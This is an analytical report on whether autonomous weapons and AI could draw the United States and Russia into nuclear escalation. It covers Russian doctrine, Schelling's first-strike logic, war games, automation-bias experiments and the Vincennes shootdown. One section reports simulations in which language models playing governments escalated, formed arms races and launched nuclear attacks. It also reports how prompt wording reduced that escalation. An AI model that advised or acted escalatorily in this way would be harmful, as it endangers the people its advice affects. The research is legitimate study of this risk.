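According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the deterrence policy Russia published in 2024 lists five conditions for possible nuclear use. One is an attack on critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Another is reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones crossing the Russian border. The Kaliningrad scenario could meet both conditions. It is unclear whether the policy treats the recently annexed parts of Ukraine as Russian territory, or whether the military has changed its actual plans.

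On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones and destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Satellite images show that it moved most of its bombers away from the bases Ukraine had hit. This was a partial test of Russia's published conditions for nuclear use, and it shows that a conventional attack on nuclear forces does not automatically trigger a nuclear response.

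The test has limits because bombers are the least important part of Russia's ability to retaliate, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to destroy the rest of Russia's nuclear forces. If American drones had destroyed the same aircraft, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether American missiles were about to follow.

Missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads create a related problem. According to the Atlantic Council (2021), a state that sees such a missile coming cannot be certain that it is conventional, and may escalate to nuclear use rather than risk absorbing a nuclear strike. Russia has fired several types of these missiles, including the Iskander and the Kinzhal, at Ukraine with conventional warheads. If Russia fired them towards a NATO country, the alliance would find it harder to assume that the warheads were conventional.

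### When striking first seems the lesser evil

The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed the fear of being attacked first in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In a simplified version of his analysis, peace brings no loss, striking first brings a loss of *A*, and being struck first brings a loss of *B*. A state that strikes first loses *A* whether or not the enemy was going to attack. A state that waits loses *B* if the enemy attacks and nothing otherwise, so if the chance of attack is *p*, its expected loss is *pB*. Striking first gives the smaller expected loss when *pB* is greater than *A*, that is, when *p* is greater than *A*/*B*.

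| Cost of striking first (*A*) | Cost of being struck first (*B*) | Chance of attack above which striking is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 200 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 95 | 100 | 0.95 |

The numbers are invented. If *B* doubles because new weapons could disarm a state that waits, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even though the enemy is no more likely to attack. Halving *A* has the same effect. When both sides have secure second-strike forces, *A* is nearly as large as *B*, so striking makes sense only if a government is almost certain of an attack. If *A* is larger than *B*, striking never makes sense.

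Schelling (1980) states the same condition by comparing two mistakes. Attacking an enemy who would have kept the peace adds a loss of *A*. Waiting for an enemy who then attacks adds a loss of *B* − *A*. If *A* is 60 and *B* is 100, these losses are 60 and 40, so a state should attack only if it thinks the odds of an enemy attack are greater than 60 to 40, which is again a probability above 0.6.

Laird's pathways affect different parts of this calculation. Fear of machine-speed attack raises *B*. Destroying a radar that serves nuclear forces raises *B* and also makes an attack seem more likely. A drone that keeps firing after a ceasefire makes an attack seem more likely too. If officials lost a drone in a tense month and put the chance of a planned attack at 69%, they would be above the threshold of 0.6. After the same loss in a quiet month, officials who put the chance at 2% would be far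 below even 0.3.

Schelling found that two governments' fears of attack need not feed each other without limit if both calculate coldly and know each other's figures. If the basic chance of attack is below both governments' thresholds for striking, neither has a reason to strike, and neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. If it is above either threshold, war follows at once, without a gradual spiral.

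Two governments' fears of attack feed each other if people act on their nerves or rely on imperfect warning systems. Schelling gives the example of a system that has to tell an attacking aircraft from a seagull. A government that is more afraid of missing a real attack will accept weaker evidence of one, so it is more likely to mistake a seagull for an aircraft and launch an attack. Its rival then has more to fear and accepts weaker evidence too. This process can die out or grow, like the feedback between two machines' alert levels.

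A state can therefore gain by improving its enemy's warning system, even at its own expense, or by visibly limiting its own ability to achieve surprise. Schelling compares this to business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

By that logic, the poor state of Russia's early-warning satellites is also a problem for the United States. In December 2025 the analyst Pavel Podvig wrote in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one satellite appeared to be working, though a later post said others might still work. *Early warning*, a page that tracks the system, listed four as possibly operational in January 2026. Four satellites could watch all potential launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably require ten. Russia also has ground-based radars, but with few satellites, its officers have fewer ways to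 check whether a radar warning is false.

The simplified calculation assumes that a government must strike now or wait passively. Real governments can disperse their forces, ask for an explanation or look for better evidence. They also cannot reliably quantify the harm each choice could cause.

### Why secure forces discourage dangerous automation

Horowitz bases the main case against the pessimists on second-strike forces. Automating parts of a nuclear arsenal may give a state more speed and endurance but less reliability. A government confident that its weapons would survive an attack can wait for better information, so it has little reason to adopt a faster system that might make a mistake. A government that fears losing its leaders or arsenal in the first minutes of a war has more reason to take that risk. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan are more tempted than the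 United States.

Leaders' reluctance to limit their own options also applies to nuclear weapons, because an automatic system would take the decision away from them. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. Horowitz argues that rapid defeat in a conventional war would not necessarily upset deterrence either, because governments already plan for nuclear decisions in that situation.

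Destroying a second-strike force also remains very hard. To eliminate mobile missiles, an attacker would have to find all the launchers at about the same time, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Submarines are even harder to eliminate because small underwater drones have limited power and communication through seawater is difficult. Tracking every submarine would take advances in batteries and electronics as well as in AI.

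Russia's arsenal fits this argument well. In *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 strategic warheads deployed: 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. Their table lists 198 of the 324 nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers. Even if a surprise attack destroyed 90% of the deployed warheads, about 180 would remain, and no plausible number of drones over the Black Sea could change that.

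Two other writers doubt that technology is the main problem. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, argues that the effect of new technology depends on which states acquire it, and that in American and allied forces it will probably reinforce stability. This is unlikely to reassure Moscow, which would face those forces. Talmadge's later article, *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), examined three Cold War cases and found little support for the idea that new technology is an independent, primary cause of escalation that states would otherwise have avoided. On this account, technology matters mostly in combination with other causes, so an American swarm would be most dangerous in a war that had already given Russian leaders reason to fear for their deterrent.

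The weak point in Horowitz's argument is that it depends on what leaders believe about their ability to retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues note that Russia's leaders have long been convinced that American missile defences could one day undermine that ability, despite the size of Russia's arsenal. Horowitz calls Russia "a large caveat" to the expectation that states will avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons. Russia considers its conventional forces inferior, so it may depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Autocratic leaders may also trust machines more than soldiers who could disobey them. Horowitz accepts that a conventional war could endanger nuclear forces if conventional and nuclear forces use the same command systems, which is also Talmadge's central concern.

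### How often accidents have started wars

Some historical evidence supports the optimists. In *The Causes of War*, the historian Geoffrey Blainey even claimed that no war is accidental, although governments often do not intend its length or outcome. A state that wants peace can usually choose not to treat an incident as a reason for war. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan mistook British fishing boats in the North Sea for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them, sinking one boat and killing fishermen. Britain prepared its fleet for war, but the two governments sent the dispute to an international commission, and Russia paid compensation.

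This record is less reassuring than it seems, because much depends on what counts as an accident. If a machine destroys an aircraft by mistake and the victim's government decides to bomb a base in response, a historian could fairly call the resulting war deliberate. All of Laird's pathways could end in such a decision. Even if Blainey is right that somebody chose every war, a government could still choose war because of a false belief.

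The nuclear record is also short. The United States and the Soviet Union, and then Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons since 1949, and no accident has led to nuclear war in those 77 years. The chance of such a record would be about 68% if the annual risk had been 0.5%, and still about 21% if it had been 2%. The record is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but it cannot establish that the risk is small. As Horowitz notes, people who credit the outcome mostly to luck will see any added complexity as dangerous, while those who credit planning and training will find the risk more manageable. The Soviet false alarm of 1983, when an officer correctly distrusted a computer's warning, lends some support to both views.

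### Perimeter and Poseidon

Two Russian systems are the clearest exceptions to the claim that nuclear powers avoid automation. The older is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. The Moscow Times (2020) repeated a common description of Perimeter, nicknamed "dead hand", as a system that would launch missiles automatically. Most accounts that Horowitz cites describe a less automatic system. If Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

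Perimeter's present status is uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues do not mention it by name, but they describe a missile regiment at Yurya that operates the Sirena-M, which apparently carries a backup transmitter for launch codes instead of a warhead. The Sirena-M recently replaced an older model, and their table lists three launchers. Russia is therefore still investing in rockets that could transmit a launch order after an attack, but this does not show whether any machine can start the process.

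Perimeter could make a crisis safer in one respect, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. If the usual accounts are right, a clash between drones would also not be enough to activate the system, because it is designed to detect signs of a nuclear attack. The worst case would combine a false detection with a conventional war that had already cut the General Staff's communications.

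Russia designed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, to cross an ocean and strike the American coast. President Putin announced it in 2018 and said in October 2025 that, in a test, its reactor had started for the first time after a launch from a submarine. Poseidon's only carrier in service is the Belgorod, a converted submarine. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, reports that the Khabarovsk, the first submarine built specifically to carry Poseidon, began sea trials on 17 August 2026. The navy still has to accept the Khabarovsk, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* (2026).

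The Poseidon torpedo is probably not ready. In March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues did not believe it was operational, and Russia had scheduled its delivery to the navy for 2027. In August, The Insider found no confirmation that a finished, deployable version exists (*Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea*, 2026).

Nilsen describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, and its speed supports that description. At its reported maximum of about 185 kilometres per hour, it would need more than two days to cover its reported range of 10,000 kilometres, so it could not destroy American missiles before they launched. By Horowitz's reasoning, such a weapon might make Russia feel more secure. But Russia already has hundreds of warheads on submarines, and an uncrewed nuclear vehicle adds a new way for something to go wrong.

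The long journey also makes Poseidon hard to recall. Newsit's *Το πυρηνικό υποβρύχιο Khabarovsk έβγαλε στη θάλασσα ο Πούτιν* (2026) quotes William Alberque, a former NATO official, who suggests that Russia could launch Poseidon early in a crisis and threaten American submarine bases unless the United States stayed out. If the two governments then reached a settlement, Russia would have to get a message to a vehicle deep underwater, where ordinary radio signals do not reach. Peacetime tests also carry some risk. According to Asia Times, the analyst Maxim Starchak points out that Russia has no obligation to notify the United States of them.

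### What Russia has built since 2020

Laird predicted in 2020 that Russia would not try to match American autonomous weapons. Russia's economy was weak, and since the Cold War it had seldom answered an American advantage in kind. Laird expected it to rely instead on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre.

The prediction about nuclear weapons and missiles has proved fairly accurate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Putin is much more interested in Poseidon, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile and the medium-range Oreshnik than in routine modernisation, even though the share of modern weapons in Russia's nuclear forces fell from 95% to 92% in 2025. Russia first fired the Oreshnik at Ukraine in November 2024 and has apparently deployed it in Belarus. It has also equipped one regiment, and most of another,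 with the Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle. But despite the money and effort spent on the Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile that Russia planned to introduce in 2018, its second known successful flight came only in May 2026.

The prediction about autonomous weapons has held up less well. Russia now launches thousands of Shahed drones a month and has probably fielded the V2U, which may be capable of full autonomy, while nobody has publicly confirmed that an American equivalent is in use. Laird could not have known in 2020 that Russia would fight a long war in which jamming favoured drones that need no radio link. Russia built these weapons to fight Ukraine, so the narrower claim that it would not respond in kind to American programmes may still be right. But it would have been wrong to conclude from that claim that only one side would bring autonomous weapons to a confrontation.

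This changes how Laird's pathways apply. NATO commanders may now fear a sudden attack by Russian drones, and machines on both sides could misread a pause in the fighting. Russia still worries far more about the threat American conventional weapons pose to its nuclear forces than the United States does about the reverse. But Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers thousands of kilometres from the front with small drones smuggled into Russia on trucks, and American bombers, which also stand on airfields, may be vulnerable to a similar attack.

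## War games and simulated crises

Nobody has yet seen autonomous weapons draw two nuclear powers into a clash, so researchers simulate such clashes with officers, officials and, more recently, language models as the players. In a typical war game, the players act as a government or a military staff, learn of an event, and decide how to respond. A script, a referee or an opposing team then determines what happens next.

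### RAND's game of machines against machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which RAND published in 2020, is an exploratory report built around a war game. Burgess Laird co-wrote it and also described four pathways to escalation in a commentary that year, so the game and the commentary are not independent evidence. The game was set in a future East Asia dominated by China, with the United States, Japan and South Korea trying to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems. The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

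The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, based in Japan, published a summary of the moves:

1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The United States launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The attack has little effect, because the carrier is not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan hold a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watches.
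3. On the instructions of its AI, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players cannot see the point of this, and the blockade fails.
4. China begins unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan send forces to hunt the submarines. China shoots down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
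6. The United States and Japan decide that this is unacceptable and sink a crewed Chinese submarine. These are the first deaths in the game.
7. China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdraw out of range and China declares victory.

The game stopped there, but the American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

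One of RAND's findings is that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but it is hard to see the effect of speed in this sequence. The destroyer confused the Americans because they did not understand the reasoning behind the move, and they would have been just as confused if China's AI had taken a week to choose it. The ships with fully autonomous missile defences provoked no reaction. People deliberately chose the most important step, sinking the submarine. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage, which could refer to speed, unfamiliar behaviour or both.

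The Sasakawa Peace Foundation instead blames the unclear intent behind the machines' actions and the fact that attacking an uncrewed target seemed like a small step. The sequence of events supports that explanation better than it supports a "flash war", but this was one game, and other players might have left the submarine alone.

In RAND's game, China left many decisions to AI but had people in the line of fire, such as the submarine's crew, while the United States and Japan kept decisions with people and put mostly machines in the line of fire. RAND considers China's arrangement more dangerous because nobody can step in before a mistake, and the mistake is more likely to kill someone. But the safer arrangement had a disadvantage for the United States and Japan, which spent the game reacting while China chose when to escalate.

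The players also switched systems to different autonomous settings to show resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. This worked poorly in step 2 and would probably fail outside a game too. An opponent cannot detect the setting, so a government would have to announce it and hope to be believed.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran a series of war games that repeated the same crisis and changed only that factor.

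The 28 players all had military experience. Lin-Greenberg assigned them at random to seven teams, each of which played an American planning staff and had 30 minutes to advise a commander on how to respond. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia has a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls on Katunian soil. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

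All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the four teams that lost a drone did. The drone teams chose responses such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border, and several players joked about the loss. One army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that lost a crew talked about the dead rather than the price of the aircraft, and two of them planned to send forces into Katunia to bring back the bodies.

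Seven teams is a very small sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever Katunia had shot down, the chance of random assignment giving the crewed aircraft to exactly those three was 1 in 35, or about 3%. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived and was rescued or captured, so deaths explain only part of the difference.

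Real governments could be less restrained than the drone teams because the games differed from a real crisis in several ways. Katunia never responded, so nobody had to deal with a second provocation. The players were American military personnel, while a president would also have to think about voters and opponents in Congress. The Predator is also old and cheap, at just over $4 million compared with $17 million for an MC-12. One officer said that the loss of an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify a strike or a special forces raid. Price is probably not decisive, though. When Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

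The drone teams still worried that doing nothing about the loss would invite more attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft, and one team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks on drones could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones to spare. In a separate war game, he found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation.

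Lin-Greenberg has since developed the argument in a book. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, the book argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", because sending a drone, or shooting one down, is less serious than risking or taking a life. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) similarly describes uncrewed systems as a potentially stabilising "half-rung".

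CNAS and Stanford University's Hoover Institution held a tabletop exercise for that report. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, set six years in the future in the South China Sea. China makes incursions into disputed waters, the United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both powers deploy large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. The organisers wanted to test rules that Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander, had drafted for the conduct of such machines. The expert players concluded that the United States should adopt the rules even if China refused.

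This exercise recorded experts' opinions of the rules but could not measure how many accidents the rules would prevent. More important for escalation, the report warns that both governments might set such rules aside in a serious crisis so they could use uncrewed systems for low-stakes moves. A government that believes it can safely escalate a little may do so when another incident would be most dangerous.

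### Whether both results can hold

RAND found that machines made escalation more likely, while Lin-Greenberg found that they made it less likely. The results are compatible because the machines had different roles. In Lin-Greenberg's games, people made every decision and the machines were only equipment that was lost, whereas in RAND's game machines also helped choose the moves.

The restraint Lin-Greenberg found also appeared at first in RAND's game, where the sinking of an uncrewed cargo ship did not immediately lead anyone to kill. The United States and Japan sent submarine hunters, many of them uncrewed, and sank a crewed submarine only after losing some of those. Wong said the team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Once people died, she said, "It was a different game after that."

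A government that shows restraint after one loss may therefore still escalate after several. Suppose, as an invented example, that the loss of a crewed aircraft has a 30% chance of leading to a strike that kills people, while the loss of a drone has a 5% chance. After seven drone losses, the chance of at least one such strike is also about 30%, and after 20 it is about 64%. Replacing crews with drones makes a crisis safer only if the number of losses does not rise too far, and because drones are cheap, both sides have reasons to accept more losses. The example also assumes that the chance stays at 5%, but it may well rise as a government loses patience.

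For the United States and Russia, this suggests that the loss of a single American drone over the Black Sea is among the less dangerous accidents, which fits the American response to the loss of a Reaper there in March 2023. An autonomous boat that shot down a crewed patrol aircraft would combine the worst features of both games, because a machine would have made the decision and people would have died.

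### Uncertainty about a rival's AI

What each side believes about the machines can also affect a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two exercises from early 2023, with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose rival, Purple State, was in a maritime dispute with Green's ally, Orange State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. The organisers divided the players at random into two groups and varied only whether each group knew how far Purple relied on AI.

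The organisers had scripted Purple to escalate no matter what Green did, but did not tell the players. The first round was a crisis without shooting. In the second, Purple fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing as many as 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. In the third, it attacked targets across the region with conventional weapons, including Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, the kind of conventional counterforce that Laird feared around Kaliningrad. The players chose responses in each round, and once the shooting started they also said which part of Purple's military network they would attack. They rated the risk of nuclear escalation on a scale from 1 to 6.

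Knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to the players' choices in the first round, to the parts of Purple's network they wanted to attack, or to their estimates of nuclear risk. More than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. But in the third round, players who knew about the AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Players who did not know chose a stronger conventional attack, still below the nuclear threshold, because they thought force would make up for what they did not understand.

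The evidence is thin for CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. A test with 29 players will miss all but large effects, so finding no significant difference does not rule out a smaller one. The one positive finding could be due to chance, because CSIS reports six main comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. The players' reasoning makes the finding more believable than the statistics alone do, since people who are unsure what they face often take more precautions than they need.

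The game also could not test a flash war, because people made all of Green's decisions and had time to discuss them. Their discussions raised problems that a theorist might have missed. Some players wanted to disrupt Purple's decision-making systems to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from outdated information and giving its leaders even worse advice. CSIS adds that an attack on these networks could blind a rival and set off a "dead hand" system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter.

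### How far people trust a machine's advice

The most common safeguard against a machine's mistake is a person who checks it. That person may accept the machine's advice when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). The problem now extends beyond laboratories. In the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly used a system called Maven to bring information about targets to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, according to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

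The largest experiment on these errors in a military setting involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and Russia. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked them to use the taper of an aircraft's wing and the shapes of its wingtip and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy. Participants practised five times, then saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with part of the picture hidden. After most of their answers, an adviser gave an opinion and they could change their minds. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

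People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, troops are most likely to trust a new system too much just after a short introduction to it.

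In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of decisions and the public in 11.6%. The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar ratio. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI made little difference to them. The public hardly distinguished between well-tested and less-tested advisers.

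Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias itself in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer. Members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9% of the trials the researchers analysed. The researchers conclude that the cadets trusted AI more appropriately, and suggest that training could be the reason.

A difference in skill is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, about the rate expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. The cadets may have resisted the adviser because they could do the task, regardless of what they had learned about AI. The two groups also answered three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey.

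Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment may also understate the problem because its adviser was wrong about as often as it was right, which gave participants little chance to get used to good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A radar operator whose system has been right 500 times in a row is in a more dangerous position than a cadet using it for the first time, and a 12-minute experiment cannot reproduce that.

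### Crises played by language models

Military staffs have begun to use language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. If a model tends to recommend escalation, an officer with automation bias could pass that advice on to a commander. Researchers have tested models for this tendency by having them play the governments in a simulated crisis. These tests provide little evidence about the simpler software on cheap drones.

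Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, describe an early and alarming experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024). Eight fictional nations, all played by the same model in any one run, interacted for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat. All of them escalated at first, even from a neutral start, and were prone to arms races and sudden jumps in escalation. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was also the only model that had not been trained further on people's ratings of its answers, which suggests that the tendency depends on training and is not inherent in language models.

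All five models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers built on the method. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, and tested whether an ordinary user could make it less likely to escalate. They varied its "temperature", a setting that makes word choice more random as it rises. They also tried adding fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. One addition summarised research on escalation, another asked the model to think privately about balancing its objectives against unwanted reactions, and a third asked it to think about ways to de-escalate. They ran each version ten times.

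| Version | Average escalation score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original instructions (baseline) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Added request to weigh objectives and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Added request to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Making the language model reason about escalation before acting reduced escalation a lot, while only telling it about escalation had little effect. Asking it to consider de-escalation cut the average number of nuclear attacks per nation in each run from 0.08 to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

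The experiment supports the narrower claim that small changes in wording can greatly change how a model plays. This is reassuring if careful people write the instructions, but less so if a tired staff officer writes them in a crisis or someone asks the model to consider how to show strength. Every version still escalated over the 14 days, and ten runs without a nuclear attack are a small sample. Even if the true chance of an attack were as high as 26% per run, all ten runs would pass without one about 5% of the time.

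The scores also depend on the researchers' choices. Starting peace talks counts for −2 and a nuclear attack for 60, so it takes 30 peace initiatives to cancel one nuclear attack in the total. A different scale would give different percentages. The list of moves matters as well, because a model can launch a nuclear attack or telephone the other side's defence minister only if the designers have included that option.

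The choice of model affects escalation as much as the instructions do. Elbaum and Panter cite a study in which Jensen and colleagues compared seven models across 400 scenarios. A small version of Llama 3.1 escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

Few studies have compared AI models directly with people who know the subject. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, an AI and a group of people each played the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The AI produced long lists of recommendations that covered nearly every aspect of the crisis, including evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communications. The people concentrated on a few problems they considered urgent and made large decisions about them. A single exercise cannot show which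 approach is safer. The AI's lists might help tired officials remember something they had forgotten, or might cause them to overlook the most important decision.

### Why games cannot give the odds of war

A game can show that a sequence of events is possible. Before RAND's game, few planners would have thought to ask what happens when an AI orders a blockade that makes no sense to the other side. Wong quotes Thomas Schelling's remark that people, however intelligent, cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. Comparing games that differ in one respect can also show the effect of that difference, as Lin-Greenberg did with drones and crewed aircraft.

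Neither kind of game can measure how likely a war is. If half the runs of a game end in war, that is at best an estimate of the chance of war once the crisis in the scenario has begun. The real-world risk also depends on how often such crises begin, which the games can't measure because their designers write the crisis into the scenario. In CSIS's game, for example, the rival was set to attack whatever the players did.

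Even the estimate of what happens after the crisis begins is doubtful. Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes and short timescales may make players bolder than they would be in real life. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that games give players a strong bias towards action, and adds that war gamers usually settle for a few runs with many uncontrolled variables. People come to a war game to do something, so they have little reason to wait for more information, though waiting is often the best move in a real crisis.

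Some war games that include autonomous systems do not address escalation. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game to compare how well remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles fight in small battles. The game did not test whether a government would go to war over one of these vehicles.

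The larger gap is that the escalation games with human players did not concern the United States and Russia. RAND and CNAS chose China as the opponent, and Lin-Greenberg and CSIS used fictional countries. Lin-Greenberg's players were American, and CSIS says future games should include more people from other countries. The Russians in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification study were urban civilians who were not asked about retaliation. These studies therefore do not establish whether Russian commanders would treat the loss of a machine as lightly as the American teams did. In the historical record, Russia's silence about the drone it lost to Turkey in 2015 is a modest reason to think they might.

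## Failures of automated systems already in use

Accident investigators can establish, sometimes to the second, what a machine and its operators did and how long the operators had to correct a mistake. But accident reports, like war games, cannot show how often automated systems fail in real crises, because investigators study the failures and rarely count the times the same equipment worked.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

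The American cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at once and helps the crew engage them. On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq War, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters, and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

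The official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), found that Aegis had tracked the airliner accurately. Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to do that. They used identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft's transponder answers a coded radio query. The airliner was sending a civilian code, but an operator also picked up a single military reply of a kind the crew associated with F-14s. The equipment's search area did not move automatically with the target, and the operator had left it on the airfield, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

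The air defence team then treated the contact as an F-14. One sailor repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, although his screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking his own display, and the captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress rejects information that does not fit what they expect.

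Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers knew of the possible threat for about four of those minutes, while he was also directing the gun battle. His adviser wanted to shoot when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers held fire. The crew radioed warnings but got no answer. Once the aircraft was within ten miles, Rogers had less than a minute to decide.

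Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether the altitude mistake affected the decision to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the mistake probably did not determine the decision, because an aircraft at the airliner's true height could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, a better display would not have saved the airliner.

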